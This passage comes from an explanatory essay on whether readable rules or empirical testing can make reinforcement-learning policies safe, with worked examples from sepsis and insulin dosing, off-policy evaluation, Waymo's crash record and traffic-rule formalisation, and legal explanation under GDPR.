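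*Artificial intelligence in health care* describes how the AI Clinician's recommendations could go wrong. Some fluid losses never appear in the electronic record, so the system might recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly waterlogged. Doctors may ignore a bizarre blood result that probably came from a bad sample, while the system treats it as accurate. And because the system uses only the patient's current state, it could recommend a sudden change in vasopressor dose that doctors would normally make gradually.

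These faults come from the data and from how the developers defined the problem. Replacing the table with a more readable policy would not fix any of them, although a doctor might notice the abrupt changes sooner.

### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well a policy would do from records of patients whom doctors treated in their own way. A common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to resemble the policy's recommendations. If π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy gives dose a in state s, and π_b(a|s) is the probability that doctors do, then the weight of patient i is the product over all time steps

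wᵢ = Π π(a|s) / π_b(a|s)

and the estimated value of the policy is the weighted average of the patients' returns Gᵢ:

V = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Sun and Tang use a version of this. Their policy selects a single dose each time, so a patient's weight would drop to zero if the doctor chose a different dose even once. They avoid this by evaluating a softened policy that follows the doctors' behaviour 10% of the time.

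Suppose doctors choose the preferred dose half the time. The softened policy chooses it with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, so each match multiplies the weight by 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 and each mismatch multiplies it by 0.1. After five steps, a patient whose doses all matched has a weight of about 25, while one with a single mismatch has 1.3. Among 1,000 patients, about 31 would match at every step and carry 77% of the total weight.

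The *effective sample size* expresses this loss as a number of patients:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

In the example, the effective sample size is about 51. If the same 1,000 patients were treated for 20 steps, it would fall to one or two, so the policy's score would depend on whether one or two people survived. Sun and Tang cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but can bias it. They also had to estimate π_b, because nobody knows how likely a doctor was to choose another dose. When they estimated it with a neural network, the effective sample size was so low that they did not present those results.

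In 2018, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, by Gottesman and colleagues, raised problems with testing these algorithms on existing patient records, using sepsis as its example. A large effective sample size would not solve all of them. For example, if doctors give high doses to patients who look unwell in ways the record doesn't capture, the method attributes those patients' deaths to the doses.

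An alternative, *fitted Q-evaluation*, trains a model on recorded steps to predict the new policy's return. It avoids the multiplied weights but uses the same records, so any error in how researchers prepared them carries over to its predictions.

### Four hazards and a penalty

The AI Clinician's developers later examined its safety more directly. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used expert opinion and earlier research to define four hazards. Two involve central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, which is a rough guide to how much fluid a patient has.

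| Patient | Hazardous dose | How often doctors gave it to such patients |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor | 2.5% |
| Low arterial and central venous pressure | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Normal arterial pressure, high central venous pressure and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Maximum fluid | 37.4% |

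The researchers then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision in the records. These are the numbers of hazardous decisions across 984,269 recorded time points:

| Who chose the dose | Hazardous decisions |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 |

The retrained policy made 12% fewer hazardous choices than the doctors, but it still made almost 19,000, because a penalty discourages a dose without forbidding it. The system's states may add to the problem. If one state includes patients with a pressure of 50 and others with a pressure of 60, a policy that chooses one dose per state can't give the two groups different doses.

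A shield could bring the count to zero, because all four hazards depend only on the chart and the proposed dose, but it is less clear whether it should. Doctors gave the "hazardous" dose to more than half of the patients with very low blood pressure, and this hazard accounts for most of the total. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. If so, a strict shield would block many sensible decisions, and the experts' rule needs more conditions before anyone enforces it. The rule against giving the maximum vasopressor dose at high pressure is a better candidate, although the researchers note that some patients, such as those with a brain injury, may need high pressure.

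The off-policy scores in the same study are hard to believe. The original policy scored 99.5, the retrained one 90 and the doctors 0. If survival was worth 100 points and death −100, as in the 2018 system, a score of 99.5 means almost every patient would survive. Roughly 20% of such patients die within 90 days, which would give the doctors a score of about 60, not 0. The drop from 99.5 to 90 also doesn't measure lost survival, because the retrained policy was scored with the penalties included. The counts of hazardous choices are more informative, because anyone can check them without estimating what would have happened to a patient.

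### Treatments paired with the wrong measurements

A more basic error, pairing each treatment with a patient state measured after it, went largely unnoticed for years. In *Off by a beat* (2026), Tang, Yao and colleagues report finding it in about 80% of the papers they reviewed on RL for sepsis. The error led to wrong recommendations in nearly half of patient states.

It is easy to make when researchers divide records into four-hour windows. Consider this invented patient:

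| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:00–12:00 | Blood pressure is steady at 70 |
| 12:30 | Pressure falls to 50 |
| 12:45 | A nurse starts a vasopressor |
| 13:30 | Pressure is 74 |
| 14:30 and 15:30 | Pressure is 76 |

The usual shortcut is to treat the average of all measurements between 12:00 and 16:00 as the state, and all treatments given in that window as the action. The average pressure is (50 + 74 + 76 + 76) / 4 = 69, so in the agent's data the vasopressor appears to have been given to a patient whose pressure was already above the traditional target of 65. But the drug had raised three of those four readings. At the bedside, the agent would have to choose a dose at 12:45 without those three readings.

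The standard correction is to pair the treatment with the window before it, as Sun and Tang do. The state then excludes measurements taken after the treatment, but it also omits the reason for the treatment. In the example, the state is now the morning's steady 70, the action is a vasopressor, and the fall to 50 appears in the next state as if the drug had caused it.

Frost and colleagues measured how often this happens in the records of 12,238 intensive care patients receiving insulin. They looked for cases where a nurse or doctor adjusted the insulin after an abnormal blood glucose reading. Half of the insulin increases came within 14 minutes of a high reading. Because the reading and the adjustment usually fell in the same window, the correction reversed their order in more than 70% of cases, and it did so more often with longer windows.

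To measure how much damage is done by converting irregular treatment records to regular time steps, researchers ran a trial on a simulator of type 1 diabetes with 30 virtual patients. A trained agent stood in for a competent but imperfect doctor and adjusted insulin at irregular intervals of up to two hours. The researchers trained three offline algorithms on the agent's records, using either the original timing or regular steps, then tested the resulting policies on new virtual patients.

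With the original timing, the two algorithms designed to improve on recorded behaviour clearly beat the simulated doctor. With four-hour windows, every policy did worse than the simulated doctor, and some did up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original timing. Fitted Q-evaluation predicted that policies trained on two-hour or four-hour windows would achieve returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the doctor's, but they only matched the doctor or did worse. Its predictions were fairly accurate for policies trained on the original timing.

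This is strong evidence that badly prepared data can make a harmful policy look excellent, because the simulator shows what the policy actually does. The size of the effect in a hospital is uncertain because the simulated doctor acted at random times, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse.

Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the original timing and telling the algorithm how long each decision lasted. In the Q-learning rule, the target then becomes

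r + γ^Δt max Q(s′, a′)

where Δt is the time until the next decision and r is the discounted reward collected in the meantime. Of the 50 studies in their review, only one modelled irregular decision times in this way. A possible drawback is that timing reveals how worried the staff were, so a policy could come to rely on it as a shortcut.

Shortening the windows is a weaker remedy. Sun and Tang compared windows of one, two, four and eight hours and found that the shorter ones gave the best overall results in one of their two training setups, but the pattern changed in the other. They could compare the policies only by off-policy evaluation, which had given misleading results in the simulator.

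### Would readable rules or medical knowledge have caught it?

A readable policy might have exposed some of the damage. If a rule recommended starting a vasopressor at a pressure of 69 in an otherwise stable patient, an intensive care doctor would probably ask why. Researchers found the Pong shortcut in the same way, by reading the policy.

But a reader has much less basis for judging recommendations about sepsis. Doctors disagree about the right balance of fluids and vasopressors, so many wrong recommendations would look like reasonable differences of opinion. The AI Clinician's policy was a table that anyone could read, yet most researchers in the field adopted its four-hour windows in the years after its publication. A reviewer who reads only the finished policy sees "blood pressure 69" and cannot tell that this figure in the training data came partly from readings taken after the treatment.

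Medical guidelines would have helped only a little. A shield that forbids extreme doses would have let most of the wrong recommendations through, because an ordinary dose can be wrong for a particular patient. Adding a guideline to the training loss could have moved the policy closer to standard care, but it would have hidden the error.

A much simpler fact would have caught the error, namely that a doctor can respond only to what has already happened. Engineers can write this as a rule that every measurement in a state must have an earlier timestamp than the treatment paired with it, and a program can check the rule across a million records. This check would not detect the reversed order that the standard correction creates, so engineers would also need a rule that no relevant measurement may be missing between the state and the treatment.

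So background knowledge was valuable here in preparing the data rather than in the policy. Most methods for combining rules with RL take the states and actions as given, so they would not have applied that knowledge to data preparation.

### What has reached patients

The AI Clinician has not yet been shown to help patients. The simulated bedside experiments described earlier used invented recommendations, so they tested the physicians' reactions rather than the policy. Frost and colleagues list the AI Clinician, published in 2018, among the systems evaluated only on past records. The same is true of a 2025 study in the medical journal JAMA about when to start vasopressin, a vasopressor, in septic shock.

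RL has come closer to being used on patients in insulin dosing than in intensive care. Blood glucose is easy to measure, responds within hours, and has an agreed target range, so it gives researchers much quicker and clearer feedback than patient deaths do.

| System | Treatment | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Clinician | Fluids and vasopressors in sepsis | Past records |
| GLUCOSE | Insulin after heart surgery | Past records and expert ratings |
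| RL-DITR | Insulin for type 2 diabetes | Trial with 16 patients and no control group |
| iNCDSS (not described as RL) | Insulin for type 2 diabetes | Randomised trial with 149 patients |

*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced GLUCOSE, which learns the range of possible returns from each dose, not only the average, so it can account for rare bad outcomes. On 920 test patients, fitted Q-evaluation scored GLUCOSE at 0.0 and the doctors at −1.29. But the researchers had trained 200 models and picked the one that did best on these same patients, which makes the score too favourable. On 649 patients from other hospitals, the gap was smaller, with GLUCOSE scoring −0.63 and the doctors −1.02.

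Two experienced endocrinologists chose the ideal doses for 20 patients with the benefit of hindsight. GLUCOSE came closer to these doses than the treating doctors had. In a blinded comparison, two other specialists rated its doses as at least as safe and effective as those of senior intensive care doctors. These comparisons are useful evidence that GLUCOSE's doses are sensible, and they don't depend on off-policy evaluation, but they can't show what would have happened to the patients if they had received those doses.

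RL-DITR, a system with RL at its core, has been used to treat patients. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, first trained a network on the records of 12,981 patients to predict how a patient's glucose would change. That network then served as a simulated patient on which a second network learned to choose insulin doses. The second network was also trained to imitate doctors' doses, which kept its own doses within a reasonable range. This imitation is a form of background knowledge, although nobody wrote it down as rules. It probably mattered, because the simulated patient was rather inaccurate. Its glucose predictions were off by about 2.1 mmol/L on average, while the target range is only 3.9 to 10 mmol/L.

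In the trial, the system recommended doses for 16 hospital patients over five days. Doctors reviewed each recommendation and adopted 90% of them. Average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and no patient had a severe episode of low blood sugar. This shows that the system can run on a ward without obvious harm. The trial is only weak evidence that the system caused the improvement, because these patients had come to hospital to get their glucose under control and would probably have improved with ordinary care too.

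A randomised trial at three Chinese hospitals dealt with that problem, but for a different system. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, assigned 149 patients either to iNCDSS, an AI dosing tool, or to senior specialists. Patients in the AI group spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 73.6% in the specialists' group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that the tool was not much worse than the specialists, and it succeeded. Several of the researchers had also worked on RL-DITR, but they never describe iNCDSS as RL, so its result isn't evidence for RL.

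The other two human trials in Frost and colleagues' review are on electrical brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and a digital programme for incontinence after prostate surgery. Neither is about choosing drug doses for critically ill patients. A decade of research on that task has produced many promising scores, but the review contains no results from a randomised trial of an RL policy for it.

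### If a trial succeeds, does anyone need to understand the policy?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine has never required doctors to understand how a treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew its mechanism, and the mechanism of lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, is still uncertain. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so evidence that a treatment works can matter more than an explanation of why.

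This is the best objection to the third premise of the argument against deep RL, that neither testing nor explanation can make up for an unreadable policy. Sepsis research supports London in one respect. A randomised trial compares patients' outcomes, so it could have exposed a policy trained on misaligned data even if nobody suspected the error. The iNCDSS trial also gives doctors a good reason to trust the tool's doses for similar patients, even if they can't follow its calculations.

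But a trial is less conclusive for a dosing policy than for a drug. Everyone who takes aspirin gets the same substance, while a dosing policy gives different treatments to different patients. A trial measures the average result, so if a policy helps most patients but gives a harmful dose to 1 in 1,000, a trial with 1,000 patients would probably still show a benefit. Drugs can also have rare side effects that trials miss, but doctors can often anticipate some of them from the drug's chemistry or from similar drugs. They have no comparable way to guess which patients an opaque policy might harm.

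A policy's effect can also change when a hospital changes its practices. If doctors start ordering blood tests on a schedule, a policy that relies on the number of tests, as in the earlier example, won't have the same effect as before, whereas aspirin will still have the same chemical effect. The trial would then be evidence about conditions that no longer exist. For this reason, *Artificial intelligence in health care* argues that developers can't settle the question of safety before deployment and have to keep updating the evidence afterwards.

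The trial also tests the doctor and the policy together, so its result may no longer apply if doctors stop checking the recommendations. If they keep checking each one carefully, the system may save them little time. Doctors in the iNCDSS trial accepted 752 of 760 recommendations, so it is hard to know how many dangerous ones they would have caught.

For sepsis, the trial itself would be a large undertaking. Suppose 20% of patients die under ordinary care and a policy could reduce this to 17%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

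7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.17 × 0.83) / 0.03² ≈ 2,600

patients in each group, or 5,200 in total. Intensive care researchers have run trials of this size, but an ethics committee would first want good reason to think that the policy is safe. At present, that reason would have to come largely from off-policy evaluation, which can rate a harmful policy as a great improvement.

London's argument therefore works better for approving a policy after a successful trial than for deciding which policy to try on patients. Before the trial, reviewers need to check the data, examine individual recommendations and block doses that doctors already know are dangerous.

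## Can testing replace understanding in autonomous driving?

Driving is the best test of London's argument, because companies already run cars without drivers and researchers can count the crashes. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has the longest record. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and they crash far less often than human drivers. Waymo uses large neural networks and trains them partly with RL, so its record is strong evidence against the claim that such systems are too opaque to use. How much the record proves depends on what else is in the car and whether the results hold after a software update or in a new city.

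### Where RL fits into a driving system

Developers usually train a network to imitate human drivers first, then improve it with RL in a simulator, rather than letting a car learn by trial and error in traffic. *SimWAM* (2026) explains that RL helps because imitation confines a policy to the behaviour in the recordings, while RL can reward good driving directly. *DriveDPO* (2025) gives the example of BC-SAC, which starts from an imitation policy and fine-tunes it in a simulator built from real driving data.

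Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes RL training on a very large scale. A simulator generates traffic that reacts to the car, a second model called the Critic evaluates the driving, and the policy receives rewards and penalties. Engineers then distil the large network into one small enough to run on board. The network also outputs an explicit list of objects and the road layout. A separate validation layer uses these to check each path before the car follows it.

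According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this layer checks each path against physical limits and traffic law, and stops the car from following any that violates them. It works much like a shield, but it is partly AI, and its techniques include RL. The crash record therefore reflects the whole system, not RL alone.

The chip maker NVIDIA uses RL on a model that writes out its reasoning. *Alpamayo-R1*, a vision-language-action model, takes in camera images, writes a short reason for its next manoeuvre and then plans the car's path for about six seconds. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the researchers first trained it on human driving and on written explanations. In the RL stage, the model makes several attempts at the same scene, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The reward has three parts:

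- a score from a large language model for how well the reasoning matches a reference explanation
- 1 point if the planned movement matches the manoeuvre in the text, and 0 if it doesn't
- a score for the path, which gets worse with collisions, jerky movement and distance from what the human driver did.

RL raised the reasoning score by 45% and the match between words and movement by 37%. The first figure is weak evidence of better reasoning, because training had optimised the model to score well with the same kind of judge. The second shows that the car more often moves as described, but not that the stated reason caused the movement. Written reasoning about doses has the same limitation.

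The RL-trained research model has driven in road tests but does not run a public service. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* presents a larger RL-trained successor and suggests using it as a teacher for smaller models that can run in a car. Electrek reported in January 2026 that the Mercedes-Benz CLA would be the first production car with NVIDIA's driving software, including Alpamayo's reasoning. The software was to launch as a driver-assistance system, which a person has to supervise. The car also runs a conventional system in parallel as a backup, according to eWeek's *Nvidia Built a Self-Driving Car That Can Explain Why It's Braking*. Of these uses, only Waymo's provides a large record of driving without human supervision.

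### A traffic rule as a formula

Instead of relying on a driving record, developers can state in advance what the car must do. Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues (2022) argue in *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* that driving data will always lack some critical situations. Developers can't collect many recordings of cars about to hit someone, for example, but they can use the laws of physics and the traffic code.

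Take the rule that a car must keep a safe distance from the one ahead. "Safe" can mean that if the front car brakes as hard as possible, the car behind can still stop in time. Let v be the speed of the car behind, t its reaction time and b its braking rate, and let v_f and b_f be the speed and hardest braking of the car in front. The car behind travels vt before it brakes and v²/2b while braking, and the front car travels v_f²/2b_f. The gap must be at least

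d = vt + v²/2b − v_f²/2b_f

Suppose the car behind is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph), reacts in half a second and can brake at 6 m/s². The car in front is travelling at 25 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s². Then

d = 30 × 0.5 + 900/12 − 625/16 = 15 + 75 − 39 = 51 metres

In temporal logic, with G for "always", the rule becomes

G(following → gap ≥ d)

A car breaks this rule through no fault of its own whenever someone cuts in 20 metres ahead. One repair uses F≤3, meaning "at some moment within the next three seconds":

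G(following → F≤3 (gap ≥ d))

The repaired rule allows the gap to be too short for up to three seconds at a time, which is long enough for the car to fall back after another car cuts in. But it also lets the car tailgate for just under three seconds when no one has cut in. Closing that loophole requires another predicate that records which car caused the short gap.

The result also depends on the assumed braking rates. If worn tyres cut the rear car's braking from 6 to 5 m/s², the safe distance rises from 51 to 66 metres. Engineers and regulators can see such assumptions in a formula and argue about them, which is much harder when a network has learned the distance from recordings.

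### Learning to change lanes under logical rules

*Towards Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using a Neuro-Symbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* (Sharifi, Yildirim and Fallah, 2023) combines rules of this kind with DQN in a system called DRLSL. The agent drives on a simulated motorway among cars whose movements come from drone recordings of a German motorway. It receives its own speed and the distances to the cars around it as input, and it can stay in its lane or move left or right.

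Before each decision, a Prolog program works out which of the eight zones around the car contain another vehicle, then lists the safe actions. Moving left, for example, is safe only if there is a lane to the left and no car in the way. DQN picks from that list, both when it explores and when it follows its Q-values. Other rules control the speed.

With the rules, the agent had no collisions during 1,500 training runs, and its reward settled after about 500. Plain DQN repeatedly crashed and left the road, and its reward took about 970 runs to settle. The researchers then switched off the safety filter and tested both networks for 50 runs in each direction of travel. The networks had trained in a left-to-right setting, so the right-to-left runs tested generalisation.

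| Result over 50 runs | DQN, left to right | DRLSL, left to right | DQN, right to left | DRLSL, right to left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 14 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Left the road | 0 | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Lane changes | 204 | 43 | 115 | 38 |

The DRLSL network never experienced a collision in training, so it can't have learned from one. It probably did well without the filter because it rarely changed lanes, which its reward discouraged. The small gap in collisions between it and plain DQN in the right-to-left runs is misleading, because plain DQN left the road in most of those runs and had less chance to hit anyone.

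These results show that rules can make learning safer and faster, but the collision rate is still far too high for a real road. Two collisions in 50 runs of about 840 metres each is roughly one every 20 kilometres. Sharifi and colleagues attribute most of DRLSL's collisions to the recorded cars, which cannot react to the agent.

One of the speed rules is also wrong in some cases, but the rule is readable enough that simple arithmetic exposes the fault. When the gap D is below a critical distance, the rule sets the braking rate at v²/2D, as if the car ahead were standing still. At 30 m/s with a gap of 40 metres, that rate is 11.25 m/s², more than most cars can manage on a dry road.

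A more recent system, SARL (2025), combines deep RL with a safety layer based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical model of safe driving. According to *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025), SARL enforces its constraints both during training and after deployment.

### How many miles without a death?

Small trials can't show that a car is safe, though some argue that a driving record can do so regardless of how the car's software works. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports tests of a driving model on a full-size vehicle, in which extra training raised the number of safe passages from one of five to four of five. If the training had made no difference and five of the ten passages would have been safe anyway, chance would still produce a split at least this uneven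 about one time in five.

Deaths are so rare that they require far more driving. Suppose a system causes deaths at a rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

If r is so high that this chance is below 5%, a record without deaths would be a surprise, so it counts as good evidence against such a high rate. The boundary is where

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/n

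After n miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n deaths per mile. This reverses the calculation for the rare drug reaction.

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate for US drivers at between 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. Taking 1.26, the number of miles needed to show that a system is at least as safe is

n = 3 / 0.0000000126 ≈ 240 million

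A single death during testing raises this to about 380 million miles. Showing that a system has at most half the death rate of human drivers would take about 480 million miles without a death.

Waymo's total has passed 240 million miles, but the formula can't be applied directly because its public comparison groups deaths with serious injuries. In that comparison, Waymo had about three crashes that caused a death or serious injury, while human drivers would have had about 58. Even if Waymo's true rate is two and a half times the observed rate, it would still be far below the human rate.

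Less serious crashes are more common, so they provide useful evidence much sooner. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so only 0.8 million miles without one would be enough to show that a system does better.

### What the crash records show

The peer-reviewed comparison with the most miles is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), in which Waymo researchers studied 56.7 million driverless miles and divided crashes into 11 types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

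Waymo's researchers have an interest in the result, so independent work matters. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers. Companies must report even minor crashes, so the researchers had to judge which of Waymo's an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles, when human rates would predict about 200.

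Insurance claims avoid some of the problems with police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models with modern driver assistance. Newer vehicles therefore can't explain the difference.

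| Evidence | Driverless miles | Outcome | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | 50 million | Crashes the police would hear about | 68% fewer |
| IIHS | 50 million | Crashes with injuries | 81% fewer |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Claims for injury | 92% fewer |
| Waymo's data to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Crashes with injuries | 82% fewer |
| Waymo's data to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% fewer |

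These comparisons are all imperfect. The human figures include drunk and exhausted drivers, so part of the gap might be an advantage that a careful human driver would also have over the average. But different sources of data show the same result, and the differences are too large to be due to chance. Waymo's cars are very probably safer than the average driver on the roads they use.

The evidence covers only Waymo's cars. US rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily.

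### New software and new cities

The formula 3/n holds only if all n miles tested the same system on the same kinds of road. Waymo's fleet drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or about 4 million a week. If the company released new software every six weeks, each version would drive only 24 million miles. Even if no one died in those miles, they would show only that the death rate was below 12.5 per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate.

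Tests of earlier versions are still relevant if the new version behaves much like them, but that is hard to establish for a neural network. Retraining can change a network's behaviour in situations nobody meant to alter, whereas when an engineer edits one rule in a list, people can work out which situations the edit affects. Developers can rerun the old tests on the new version, but these cover only the situations someone included.

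Waymo can reasonably answer that its road record tests its release process as well as its software. If the process has approved many versions and they all did well, that is some reason to trust the next approval. But it is weaker evidence than 271 million miles with one version would be, because bad releases might be rare and the worst fault in one might take months to appear.

A new city raises a similar problem. IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin. Waymo had driven little in Austin by then, and its later data from 21 million miles there show 84% fewer injury crashes. The early figure was probably bad luck, but nobody could have known this at the time. None of the cities in Waymo's comparison has much snow, so its record provides almost no direct evidence about icy roads.

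### Building a safety case

Developers have no driverless safety record before the first driverless mile, so they need another way to justify it. A *safety case* is an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Waymo prepares one for its driving system and says it uses its crash data only to check the conclusion afterwards.

Imrie and colleagues propose a method for RL, AMLAS-RL, which adapts an existing one for other kinds of machine learning. It has six stages:

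1. Define where the system will operate and what safety requires of it.
2. Turn this into requirements for the RL policy.
3. Plan the training, the developers' tests and a separate verification.
4. Design the reward, train the policy and run the developers' tests.
5. Have an independent team verify the policy, using a plan the developers haven't seen.
6. Test the policy inside the complete system and keep a log of its errors.

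A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. The researchers tried the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones. The independent team also used *model checking*, which calculates the probability of each outcome in a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle.

| Test | Reached goal (at least 60%) | Average steps in unsafe zones (limit 20) | Hit obstacle (at most 10%) |
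|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, 1,000 runs | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Independent team, 500 runs | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Independent team, 250 runs starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Model checking | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

The vehicle passed every test except the one that started near the obstacle. Model checking showed no problem because it averaged over all starting positions. As with Pong, someone had to choose the right test conditions, and the method helped by having people who had not built the policy choose them.

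The example also shows how easy it is to claim too much in a safety case. A score of 60.2% over 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of 57%, which is below the requirement. The second requirement forbids more than 20 steps in unsafe zones on any trip, but the test results give only the average, which means many trips could have exceeded the limit. The paper's formal requirements also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as printed they require a collision in at least 60% of runs. This is evidently a misprint, but a computer would check the formula as written.

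### What standards and regulators ask

Imrie and colleagues say that conventional safety standards have failed to address the distinctive features of machine learning. Their example is ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. It calls for engineers to trace each safety requirement to the software that implements it, but a network that learned to brake for pedestrians has no particular lines of code that implement the braking. Researchers have proposed ways to adapt the standard, and AMLAS-RL is one attempt to supply the missing argument that a learned system is safe.

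US regulators instead monitor outcomes through crash reports. California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report crashes since 2014, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, has done so since 2021. Researchers can use these reports to study what happened on the road, but companies don't have to explain what their networks learned. The reports are also an inadequate check on outcomes without mileage data, which researchers need to calculate crash rates. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) considers the present system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of self-driving cars.

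### How far the road record answers the argument

Large neural networks make the decisions in Waymo's cars, and people can't read those networks well enough to predict every decision. The cars still have a better safety record than human drivers, so it is possible to deploy such a system safely. For crashes that happen often enough to measure, testing has largely made up for the lack of understanding, contrary to the argument's third premise.

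The record doesn't refute the argument's conclusion, which is about standard deep RL. Waymo's system uses detailed maps, draws on human driving data and checks each path against physics and traffic law, rather than starting from nothing and learning by crashing on real streets. Waymo itself rejects using a single network to turn camera images straight into steering, because it says people can't trust a black box. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo's competitors increasingly rely on such networks, which gives Waymo a commercial reason to reject them. But Waymo also gave its own cars the extra layer of checks, at some expense.

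Waymo's experience supports arguments both for and against using background knowledge. The company replaced many specialised modules with a few large models because it found that data were a better guide than "brittle human priors" to what matters in a scene. But it kept explicit knowledge for the limits that a path must not break, much as a shield does.

Driving also suits this approach better than intensive care does, because Waymo can practise for billions of miles in a simulator and its cars can often stop when no path looks safe.

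## What does the law require, and can rule-based agents provide it?

The law matters to the argument against deep RL in two ways. Some systems make decisions about a person's legal position, such as whether they get credit or bail, and the people affected need reasons they can challenge. Crash statistics can help justify putting a car on the road, but statistics like these don't explain why a computer refused a particular customer a contract. Other systems, such as cars, have to obey the law while doing another task, and their engineers need a way to write down rules that are full of exceptions.

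### Does reinforcement learning decide legal cases?

Law appears in the argument mainly as an example. Glanois and colleagues treat it more as a source of concerns about safety, accountability and privacy, which any autonomous system can raise, than as a field of its own like driving or medicine. The best-known programs that affect people's legal position, such as COMPAS and credit scores, predict how someone will behave and are not usually RL policies. Some organizations may use RL for such decisions, but the argument doesn't depend on a known case.

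RL is also poorly suited to these decisions. A judge can't try out verdicts to see which earns the most reward, and lawyers disagree about which past verdicts should be rewarded. RL is more likely to enter legal work through language models, which developers train partly with RL. These models can draft both a decision and the reasons for it.

### Legal reasons and model explanations

A reasoned legal decision needs a rule, the facts as the decision-maker found them, and the reasoning that applies the rule to those facts. Suppose a phone company refuses anyone with two unpaid bills from the past year. Its reasons for refusing one customer would be that rule, the finding that she left her March and June bills unpaid, and the conclusion that both bills count under the rule. She can challenge any of these. She could argue that the company isn't allowed to use such a rule, that she paid the June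 bill, or that the March bill is in dispute and shouldn't count as unpaid.

A policy made of logical rules could contain

refuse(X) ← unpaid(X, B), unpaid(X, C), recent(B), recent(C)

where B and C are different bills. A feature-importance list for a neural network might instead give payment history 60%, age 25% and address 15%.

| What the customer needs | Logical rule | List of important features |
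|---|---|---|
| The rule | Yes | No |
| The facts | Yes, the two bills | Only the kinds of data that mattered |
| The step between them | Yes, she can check each condition | No |
| Authority for the rule | No | No |

The list gives her almost nothing to dispute. She can't tell whether the company has the wrong bills on file or whether her age counted for or against her.

A learned rule falls short of a legal one in the last row. A court can cite a statute and a company can cite its contract terms, but the only justification for a rule learned from reward is that it raised the reward in training. If customers on one street often paid late, a system could learn a readable rule that refuses everyone who lives there. Readability helps because a lawyer can read the rule and object to it, but it doesn't make the rule lawful.

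### The right to an explanation in European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, apart from some exceptions. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The ruling was about credit, but a hospital whose doctors accept nearly every dose that an AI recommends might face a similar question.

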